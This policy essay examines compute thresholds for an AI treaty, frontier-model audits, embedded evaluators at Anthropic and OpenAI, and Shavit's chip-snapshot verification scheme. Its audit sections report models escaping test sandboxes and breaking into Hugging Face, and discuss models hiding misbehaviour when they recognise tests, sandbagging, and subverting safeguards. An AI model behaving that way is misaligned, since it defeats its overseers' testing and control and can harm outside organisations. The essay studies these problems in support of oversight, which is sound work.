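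This is a much better argument for a monitoring threshold than for a cap. A cap bans models on the basis of a crude proxy alone, so the MIRI draft would outlaw a harmless chatbot trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP as well as a dangerous one. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability itself, but they have no reliable way to predict it before training. They settle for a compute cap because they believe one mistake could be fatal.

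Heim and Koessler compare thresholds by their distance from the frontier. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the level used in President Biden's executive order, probably covered only models larger than any that existed in 2024. A threshold of 10^25 also covered the leading models of the day, as the EU intended. A threshold of 10^24 would have been "very cautious", with a large margin of safety but also a large risk of burdening companies whose models turned out to be harmless.

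They add that, other things equal, stricter duties should come with higher thresholds. The MIRI draft instead combines the strictest duty, a ban, with the lowest cap among the current proposals. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Stopping a harmless model wastes money and delays useful products, while the harm from missing a dangerous one depends on what that model does. People who think a missed model could cause human extinction will accept many needless bans.

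### What belongs in the total

A threshold on "training compute" leaves open which operations count as training, and that choice can determine whether a model exceeds the threshold.

Heim and Koessler advised counting only pre-training, the long initial run on general data. That was reasonable in 2024, when post-training usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and no more than 14% in any case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model. Companies also fine-tune the same model many times, so a full count would require a new calculation for every version. The EU and California still count post-training, and a recital to the EU's AI Act also includes compute used to generate training data before release.

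Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, have since made the advice to ignore post-training outdated. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives an illustration. With the older methods, a developer might spend $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. The techniques that appeared around September 2024 could achieve the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. The tenfold saving on pre-training is a rough estimate from limited data and varies with the test used.

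Post-training compute has also grown quickly. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale it up tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that began at 1% of pre-training compute would equal it after eight months, and leaving it out would omit half of the total. Epoch AI did not expect such growth to last much more than a year.

So a treaty should count post-training, but counting it does not restore the link between compute and capability. In Epoch AI's illustration, post-training adds only 10% to the cost of pre-training. If compute follows cost, a developer could honestly declare 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP for a model as capable as one that used to need 10^26. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) proposed that the United States count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, because they found a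 measurable performance gain of about 2% at roughly that point. On the same assumption about cost, their rule would not count the post-training in Epoch AI's example, which uses only 10% of the pre-training compute.

Distillation makes it harder to decide which compute to count. A developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a large "teacher", and the student gains much of the teacher's ability. Suppose a teacher with 500 billion parameters took 10^26 FLOP to train. Generating a trillion tokens of training data for the student, at about two operations per parameter per token, takes another 10^24 FLOP, and training the student takes 5 × 10^24. The student's total is 5 × 10^24 FLOP if only its own training counts, 6 × 10^24 if generating the data also counts, and about 1.06 × 10^26 if the teacher's training counts too. Only the last total exceeds the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

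Counting the teacher's compute seems excessive when thousands of people are making small students from one openly released model, since every student would count as a frontier model. Leaving it out lets a company hide how capable a model is by reporting a small compute figure. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a compromise, in which regulators assume that building on another model can cut the compute needed by up to a factor of ten. Under that rule, the student would count as up to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The factor of ten is makeshift because, as they acknowledge, their estimates come from experiments that weren't designed to measure such savings.

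A developer can also divide one large run into several smaller ones. It might train a modest model, add parameters and continue training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this technique, called model expansion, saves 20% to 76% of the compute. Three stages of 4 × 10^24 FLOP each would stay under a threshold of 10^25 if each counted as a new run, although together they come to 1.2 × 10^25. The remedy is to add up all the compute that went into a model, including compute used by earlier owners. Hooker points out that this becomes awkward when one developer publishes a model and another continues training it.

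Developers can spread a training run across places as well as across time. Hooker doubts that anyone could trace a run on chips that belong to many different participants. Scher and colleagues try to close this gap by counting chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if somebody has networked them to work on the same job. Their definition also limits the cluster's memory to 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s, which makes it harder to train a big model across many small sites. These rules mostly close the legal gap, but an inspector would still have to discover that small clusters in different cities were working together.

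The laws and most of the proposals do not count inference compute, but a developer can often get better answers from the same model by letting it think for longer or try many times. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than is most economical can substitute for about 100 times more training compute. In mathematics and coding, they estimate that 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can substitute for 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP might then perform like one trained with 10^26, if someone paid for the extra inference on every question. This would be a poor way to serve millions of customers, but it might suit a government or a criminal group with one important project.

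Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to take inference into account when they calculate thresholds. A declaration made before training probably couldn't include it, because the developer doesn't yet know how much computation users will buy. Scher and colleagues would not control methods that leave a model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting. They admit that progress through inference is an early sign that AI may come to depend less on large training runs, but they think their agreement would probably suffice if governments adopted it soon.

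### Hooker's critique and the case of GPT-5

Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds, as written at the time, were short-sighted and likely to fail. Much of her evidence comes from small models that beat large ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On a public leaderboard, the best scores by models of up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. She attributes such gains to better data, instruction tuning, distillation and other techniques that add little to the count of training compute.

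These comparisons are weaker than they look, because Hooker ranks the models by parameters, but compute also depends on the number of training tokens. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about twice as much as training one with 176 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens. Her broader point still holds, because better methods do get more out of each operation.

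She also objects that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26, and that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities appear at which scale. For example, the executive order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. xTrimoPGLM already exceeded that threshold by a factor of six but did not seem much riskier than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training data.

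Heim and Koessler also had doubts about a biology threshold because specialised biological tools need about one-hundredth as much compute as general models, so many more laboratories could afford them. A single threshold for general models will miss dangerous specialised ones, and a second threshold low enough to catch them would cover many harmless projects.

They reply that Hooker neglects what thresholds are for. She complains that a threshold treats two models trained with the same compute alike, even if only one had safety training, but they answer that the tests that follow can distinguish the two models. They also argue that a developer who evades the threshold by using less compute gets a worse model, whereas better algorithms arrive gradually and regulators can adjust for them. They did not expect improvements after pre-training to let a model skip several generations of scaling.

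Another objection, from Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, is that a threshold gives developers another reason to find ways to use less compute. This probably matters little for a reporting duty, since developers already want to save money on compute, but it could matter a great deal under a cap, where using compute more efficiently would be the only legal way to build a better general model.

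GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is a test of these positions. Earlier generations of GPT had each used about 100 times more compute than the one before. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks, including coding. Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI, under pressure from competitors, focused on post-training a smaller model because it lacked the time, data and spare compute to do the same at GPT-4.5's scale.

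This comparison covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, and its *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. A threshold on single runs covers little of the compute used for experiments.

After GPT-5, nobody can assume that the most capable model is the one with the largest training run. Epoch AI found that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, while the compute used in the largest runs was growing fivefold a year. If GPT-4 took around 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a common estimate, most of those models fell above the EU's threshold and below California's. A low enough threshold could therefore still roughly identify the leading models, but compute was a poor guide to which of them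 was most capable. Epoch AI expected the slower growth among leading models to be temporary, and thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

Heim and Koessler suggested that regulators leave a roughly tenfold margin for future improvements in post-training. If Epoch AI's estimate for reasoning models is right, such improvements would have used up that margin within a year or so.

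### How a fixed number ages

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, a capability that takes *C* FLOP today will take *C* / *r*^*t* after *t* years. The table applies this to a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today. The last column shows how long 16 H100s would need at 40% utilisation, if the model fitted in their memory.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | FLOP needed after three years | Time on 16 H100s |
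|---|---|---|
| None | 10^25 | 50 years |
| 3 times | 4 × 10^23 | 22 months |
| 6 times | 5 × 10^22 | 12 weeks |
| 16 times | 2 × 10^21 | 4 days |

At the slowest of these rates, a determined group could use undeclared chips to match a model trained today with 10^25 FLOP in under two years. At the fastest rate, the training run needed to match it would fall below even the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold, and anyone with 16 H100s could legally complete it in a week.

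The rate of 3 is a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, which Scher and colleagues adopt. It is a historical average, and researchers have little to check it against. Heim and Koessler found only a few papers on the subject and no agreement on which measure of performance to use or when in a model's development to apply it.

The rates of 6 and 16 times a year are scenarios, but neither is far-fetched. If efficiency improves threefold a year for three years and one extra advance cuts the compute needed tenfold, as reasoning methods may have done, the total gain is 270 times, or about 6.5 times a year. Two such advances would make it nearly 14 times a year. Epoch AI also found that open models small enough for a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. This suggests fast progress, but it is weaker evidence of how much compute is needed to train a model from scratch, because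 a small model may have learned much of its ability from a larger one.

Efficiency gains are a reason to lower a threshold over time, but the growing number of large models is a reason to raise it. Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models that appeared to exceed 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 by the end of 2028, 81 of them above 10^26 FLOP, with more models added each year than the year before. Cheaper chips contribute to this growth. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of compute a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years.

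Heim and Koessler point out that cheaper chips let more people build a 10^25 FLOP model but do not make the model itself more dangerous. The EU's law tells the Commission to consider "increased hardware efficiency" when it updates the threshold, and they suspect that the drafters confused the two effects. Regulators may also learn that models of a certain size are harmless, or society may get better at coping with them, and either would justify a higher threshold. For these reasons, Heim and Koessler think a threshold should not need to fall faster than algorithms improve.

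A treaty can avoid much of this dilemma by letting the monitoring threshold and the cap move separately. If inspectors have too many harmless models to examine, they can raise the monitoring threshold. A cap meant to keep capability from rising has to come down as methods improve, but no formula agreed in advance could set it safely. After three years, the right cap would be about 150 times higher if efficiency improved 3-fold a year than if it improved 16-fold. Heim and Koessler want domestic regulators to review their thresholds at least every couple of months, far more often than governments normally amend treaties.

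### Other triggers, and what an inspector could check

A threshold on cluster speed is the easiest alternative for a foreign inspector to check, because the inspector can count chips and examine cables without seeing a model. President Biden's order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, included one for cloud providers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that it covered clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second with networking faster than 100 gigabits a second. That speed is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, which at 40% utilisation could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in a month. A speed limit also restrains inference, which a training threshold does not cover. However, it treats data centres that serve customers the same as those that train frontier models, and a developer can avoid it by using half the chips for twice as long.

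Spending is much harder to check. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million, a 10^26 run would not have been covered. At the same rental price but 40% utilisation, the run would cost about $125 million and would have met the spending test. A government that owned the cloud company could set any price. A fixed sum will also buy about ten times as much compute after seven years if price-performance keeps doubling every 2.1 years. The revenue tests in current state laws would work no better in a treaty, because a military laboratory has no revenue.

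Measured capability is closer than compute to what governments care about. Heim and Koessler rate it a better guide to risk, but harder to measure, easier to game and harder for outsiders to verify. Testers can only examine a model once training is under way, and failing to find an ability does not prove the model lacks it. A company, or conceivably the model itself, might deliberately lower the test score. A foreign inspector would also need access to the model, which the developer and its government may regard as secret.

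"Effective compute" tries to combine compute with capability. If a new method is four times as efficient as a reference method, a run of 10^24 FLOP using the new method counts as 4 × 10^24. In principle, this would keep a threshold from becoming outdated. An early version of SB 1047 similarly covered any model that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, but the final bill dropped this provision. Using effective compute requires someone to measure the efficiency gain, the result depends on the test, and the developer would have to reveal how good its algorithms are. Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators not use effective compute for now.

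AAthreshold defined relative to the frontier would update automatically. Heim and Koessler mention a rule that sets it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. Hooker proposes a percentile of the models released each year, combined with an index of several measures of risk. Either rule would keep the number of regulated models manageable, but it would not hold capability at a safe level, because the threshold would rise whenever developers trained larger models. Inspectors could calculate the threshold from declared runs, but a state with a larger secret run would know that the true frontier was higher.

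Total compute and cluster speed therefore look like the best measures for verification between rivals, with capability tests as a second stage. Heim and Koessler rate compute as highly verifiable, but their rating describes what is possible in principle. Ansari found that the EU, American and British arrangements all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check. In a large data centre, the hardware formula gives only an upper limit on training compute. A site with 100,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in three days and go back to serving customers. An inspector who counts the chips can establish that such a run was possible, but needs evidence of what the chips were doing to find out whether it happened.

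## What an audit triggered by the threshold would examine

Crossing a compute threshold only marks a model for closer examination. The conditional treaty would then require three audits, covering the model and the developer's management and information security. Scholefield and colleagues leave most of the procedure to the AI security institutes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes in more detail what auditors would need to see and how far others could rely on their findings.

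The company in the earlier example, which trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP on 30,000 H100s over 48 days, would exceed the threshold if the institutes set it at 10^25 FLOP.

### Before training

The conditional treaty does not describe advance notice of training runs, but the institutes would struggle to schedule tests during development without it. The company would tell its national institute how large the model is, how much text it will learn from, which chips will train it and when. The institute could then calculate the total compute and confirm that the run exceeds the threshold, but it would know almost nothing about how dangerous the model would be. The treaty has no licensing step, so the company could begin training unless the institute already considered the risk unacceptable.

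The institute could also ask to review a safety case, a structured argument in which the developer identifies hazards, works out how they could lead to harm, and gives evidence that its precautions keep the risk below the regulator's limit. For example, the developer might argue that its model will be unable to help a novice make a pathogen, and name the test results that would prove this claim wrong.

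Before training there is no model to test, so reviewers can only judge whether the company's safety argument is coherent. The review is still useful because a company that has committed to a standard in advance will find it harder to explain away a bad result. The UK's AI Security Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI have published a template for a safety case about cyberattacks.

Much of the security and management work could also begin now, since the data centre, staff and procedures exist before the model does. With a training run of 48 days, the auditors would have little choice but to start this early, because Brundage and colleagues expect even a moderately thorough audit to take months.

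### During training

What auditors can learn during the run depends on their access. With black-box access, an auditor sends prompts to a model and reads the answers, as a customer would. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's parameters and the intermediate numbers it computes, and can train the model further. Grey-box access falls between the two.

The institutes' periodic tests would need grey-box or white-box access. The company would give the testers checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training), which they could compare with samples of the training logs. Testing a checkpoint can show that a dangerous ability has appeared, but it can't rule out that one will appear later.

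If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, the state would have to stop the run. At Heim and Koessler's rental price of $1.80 an hour per chip, 30,000 idle H100s would cost about $1.3 million a day. The company could put the chips to other work, but it would probably fight any pause based on weak evidence.

Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation group Apollo Research, argues that this is too late, because some of the most severe risks of losing control of a model may arise while a company is using it internally.

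Break-ins in 2026 showed that a model can do damage before anyone releases it. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research points out that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught a problem that arose much earlier in development. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had escaped from supposedly sealed test environments and entered other organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet tested that number.

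Outsiders have already examined some internal models. For *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several companies gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, access to their most capable internal models and to the reasoning these models write out before they answer, and explained how they used and monitored AI internally. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company is about to release a model. However, the companies decided which confidential information METR could publish.

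### Testing the finished model

Once training ends, auditors can test the model that the company means to use or sell. They would run private tests for skills such as hacking and manipulation, and try to provoke dangerous behaviour. They would also need a version without safety guardrails, because a thief or a clever user may get around them. They could repeat some of the company's own tests to find out whether it had reported only the flattering results.

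American and British institutes have jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in this way. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside tests of GPT-5 for long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks.

Such tests support only modest conclusions. Brundage and colleagues give the example of auditors who query a system for three weeks and find no evidence that it can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. Results can also change a good deal when testers reword the prompts. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe.

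A further difficulty is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test will look safer than it is. Suppose it misbehaves in a fraction *p* of real tasks, and recognises a fraction *q* of the auditors' tests. It will then misbehave in only *p*(1 − *q*) of the tests. If auditors run *n* independent tests and see no misbehaviour, they can be about 95% confident that

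*p* < 3 / (*n*(1 − *q*))

If a model completes 3,000 tests without an incident and recognises none of them as tests, the upper limit on its incident rate, *p*, is 0.1%. If it recognises nine tests in ten, the limit rises to 1%, and if it recognises them all, the tests provide no information about *p*. Auditors usually don't know *q*, the share of tests the model recognises. Even a limit of 0.1% would allow up to 1,000 incidents in a million tasks.

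Auditors can respond by examining the model's internals, which Brundage and colleagues propose as a way to investigate sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test. Auditors can also study records of real work, where there is no test for the model to recognise. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research check whether its models had tried to subvert safeguards during internal use. Studying records is promising, but it can only find behaviour that the company's records capture.

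### The decision

After the tests, the institutes must decide whether the risk is acceptable, but there is no agreed pass mark. Scholefield and colleagues discuss an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that dangerous-capability tests are easier to interpret when a model does badly. A model that cannot answer questions about biology is unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon, but one that can answer them isn't necessarily dangerous. Righetti suggests tests that would persuade a sceptical government, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon. A serious trial would provide much better evidence, but it might well take longer than the 48 days of training.

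Miotti and Wasil would put the burden of proof on the developer, as regulators do in other high-risk industries. Ideally, the developer would have to show that it understands how its model reaches conclusions. They admit that no developer can do this yet and that broader risk assessments may be needed instead.

Safety cases are a practical compromise because they can combine test results with evidence about security and monitoring. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a similar approach, in which outside evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's specific safety claims. This gives auditors something definite to check, but a company could choose claims that are easy to support, so a treaty would do better to specify the claims. Governments would also have to agree on how much risk is tolerable, because that is a political decision auditors cannot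 make for them.

A company might refuse to hand over evidence. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors then draw adverse conclusions, as financial auditors do, unless the company has a good reason for refusing. Without such a rule, a company would gain by withholding damaging evidence.

### After release

An approved model can become riskier without further training if its developer relaxes a filter, lets it search the internet or connects it to new software. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift" and want audit findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as management once or twice a year, respond to events such as a new release, and use automated monitoring for the rest. They could also compare statistical patterns in a model's output to check that the model on sale is the one they tested.

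The conditional treaty gives the institutes less power at this stage. It requires states to pause a model's development, but a pause would not by itself take a released model off the market. A government would need national powers like those of the European Commission to do that.

### The three audits and what they miss

The threshold directs auditors' attention to a single training run, but the risk depends on the whole company. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may be right about the part they examined and still be badly wrong about the company. A developer has many models at once, including early checkpoints, special versions for customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. In the example, auditors might approve the 5 × 10^25 FLOP model while a smaller one, trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, has unrestricted access to the company's computers.

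Even a good audit of a model can't establish whether someone could steal its parameters. At least two frontier AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen, according to Brundage and colleagues. A company may protect its public service with passwords, usage limits and checks for abuse, but leave the stored parameters exposed. Anyone who stole them could run the model without those protections.

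A security audit would look for such gaps, but excellent security does not make a model harmless. The audit also has to cover more than outside attacks. The Hugging Face incident began with OpenAI's own agents, so auditors need to examine which systems a model can reach from inside the company, in addition to who has access to it.

An audit of management would examine how the company assesses risks, reduces them and responds to emergencies. It would also cover the company's safety culture, an idea from the nuclear industry. The International Atomic Energy Agency assesses safety culture by visiting nuclear sites, reading documents and asking staff about their attitudes to safety and understanding of the risks. Such an audit can reveal that a company ignores its own rules, but even well-run procedures can be based on a mistaken view of what the model can do.

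Interviews also depend on staff feeling free to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed their account and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. One of the dismissed employees said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

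### The assurance a treaty needs

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. The costs and dates in the table are their rough estimates from January 2026. The dates for the two highest levels assume that large investments begin soon.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What it can miss | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
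| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, some internal information | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2 | Months | Grey-box access, compute records, staff interviews | Secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box access to all models, all relevant staff and decisions | Compromised monitoring, tampered chips | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
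| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice, several independent teams | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It calls AAL-4 "treaty-grade" and intends it for agreements between states, with cooperation between the United States and China as a possible use. It also describes AAL-4 as infeasible today, so the late 2027 date is better read as a hope.

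The audits in the conditional treaty, which involve periodic tests and accredited private firms, look closer to AAL-2 or AAL-3. That could be enough for a government checking whether one of its own companies is being careless, but not for a rival government, which would have to consider that the company's own government might be helping it to cheat. An AAL-2 audit assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditors, and Brundage and colleagues concede that a very sceptical party would not rely even on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high.

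One solution is for national institutes to audit their own companies at the lower levels, while a separate verification system checks how each side uses its chips. If each side also wanted to check the other's judgement of a model's safety, foreign experts would need access to the model itself, which governments and companies are least likely to grant.

Auditors could get some of this access through technical means such as a secure enclave. This is a protected part of a chip that lets an auditor run secret tests on a secret model without either side seeing the other's material. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this on H100 chips with software from OpenMined, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

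Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle to an audit. At $1.80 per chip-hour, the 48-day run would cost about $62 million, so a $1 million audit would add less than 2%.

### Illinois makes audits compulsory

Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers when its governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that a large frontier developer must have an annual audit starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The Act uses the same revenue and compute tests as California's law, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), so it would not cover the 5 × 10^25 FLOP run either.

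The auditor must assess whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act and whether its internal controls work, so this is mostly a management audit. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds that auditors need expertise in frontier-model safety and must have no financial conflicts. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the Act requires developers' safety frameworks to cover certain subjects, including cybersecurity and the internal use of models. But each developer writes its own framework, so a developer that made only modest commitments and met them might pass.

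The Act requires large developers to send the state's emergency management agency regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using frontier models internally, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). These developers must also give staff an anonymous way to report problems, which could help auditors find what the official documents leave out.

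The penalties are small for companies of this size. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Audits under the Act are therefore more likely to influence companies through publicity and investor pressure than through fear of fines.

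California has considered other ways to involve private auditors. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models, and the 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with a state agency. As of July 2026, California still did not require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

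### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. On 29 September Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump.

The accord is one page long and nobody can enforce it. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a writer who negotiated security agreements with companies for the US government notes that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. They use the firmer "will" only to promise regular meetings about standards and best practices.

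Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Six METR staff received office space, company computers and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, although Anthropic may remove customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model design. METR may then describe the kind of material removed and say whether it agrees with the removals, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

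METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom. SecureBio, a biosafety non-profit, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them. The consulting firm Accenture is also an embedded evaluator, but Anthropic pays for its work and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter against this kind of commercial tie. Anthropic lists independence among the things evaluators need, and its choice of Accenture is hard to defend by that standard.

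OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of Altman's pledge. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can publish what it learns from employees only after OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research establishes it independently.

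METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can set its own priorities within it. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests, and Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Critics object most to the limits on whom the assessors can interview and what they can see. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo Research may interview and can withhold information for security or intellectual property reasons. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) In an NPR report reposted as Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI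 replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list.

The two programmes make the access required by the conditional treaty look more practical. They also show how much access can differ when companies set the terms. Both companies made similar promises in the same month, but only Anthropic gave an evaluator access close to that of its own staff. A treaty or national law would need to specify access to people and records as well as models, and give the institutes power to act on their findings.

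### Finding enough auditors

Few organisations can do this work, and they are small. CNBC reports that most are non-profits and that it is unsettled who should pay them. A company that pays its auditor can encourage leniency by threatening to hire another. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and observe waiting periods before moving between industry and auditing. At the higher levels, they want someone other than the audited company to pay. They also recommend a body to accredit auditors and punish bad ones, similar to the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States.

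The investigation of the Hugging Face incident was short of people. Two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, and they had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones quotes one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying that the agents' outputs were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Automation will therefore help less than one might hope, at least until auditors can trust it.

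About 20 models had exceeded 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, and the median forecast is 165 by the end of 2028, an average of 36 new models a year. A team like Apollo Research's, with six people working for four months, uses two person-years, so a treaty that required one such team for every new model would need roughly 70 full-time specialists. Apollo Research is examining only whether models might secretly work against their developers. An audit of every major risk, as well as security and management, would take several times as many people.

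A few hundred auditors would be a large number for this field, though a small one by the standards of accounting. Tom's Guide cites a film's estimate that fewer than 200 people focus specifically on AI safety. That estimate is probably too low, but even if the true number is several times higher, many of a treaty's auditors would need training before they could start inspections. Those who worked for public bodies on the most sensitive tests would also need security clearances.

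## Checking how declared data centres use their chips

Auditors who test a company's newest model and foreign inspectors who count its chips still don't know what else those chips have been used for.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors must establish that a developer made its declared models in the way it claims, that these models have the properties the agreement requires, that the chips in known data centres did nothing else, and that nobody has hidden other data centres. Audits cover the models' properties, and finding hidden data centres relies on chip registries and intelligence agencies. The other two tasks depend on record-keeping. A rival government wants proof that the chips in a declared data centre ran only the jobs its owner claims, and the owner wants to provide it without handing over model parameters,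 data or code.

### Shavit's scheme, step by step

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed one of the earliest detailed schemes. (Chinchilla is a language model.) It would work like this:

1. Firmware, the built-in software on each AI chip, interrupts the chip at random moments, perhaps once every ten days on average. It copies the part of the model in the chip's memory to the owner's own storage. It also computes a hash of the copy, a short string that would change if anyone altered a single digit of the original. The chip keeps the hash or sends it to a server that the inspector trusts.
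2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run. This contains the settings, the data in the order the model saw them, and checkpoints saved along the way. The inspector receives only hashes of it.
3. The inspector picks chips at random and examines them, either in the data centre or at a neutral site. This means checking the serial number, reading the stored hashes and looking for signs of tampering.
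4. For each snapshot, the developer must produce the matching transcript. The two sides load it onto a "trusted cluster", a small set of computers that both trust and that has no outside connection. There they confirm that the transcript matches its hashes and re-run randomly chosen segments of training, each from one checkpoint to the next. The result should be almost identical to the checkpoint the developer saved.
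5. Software on the trusted cluster then checks the transcript against the treaty, for example by adding up the operations or testing the finished model.

The scheme works because a model's parameters depend on everything that happened in training. Even the fragment of a large model held on one chip contains millions or billions of values, which another training run is extremely unlikely to reproduce. A single snapshot therefore lets an inspector demand the history of the whole run. Shavit would treat a refusal to provide it as a sign of guilt.

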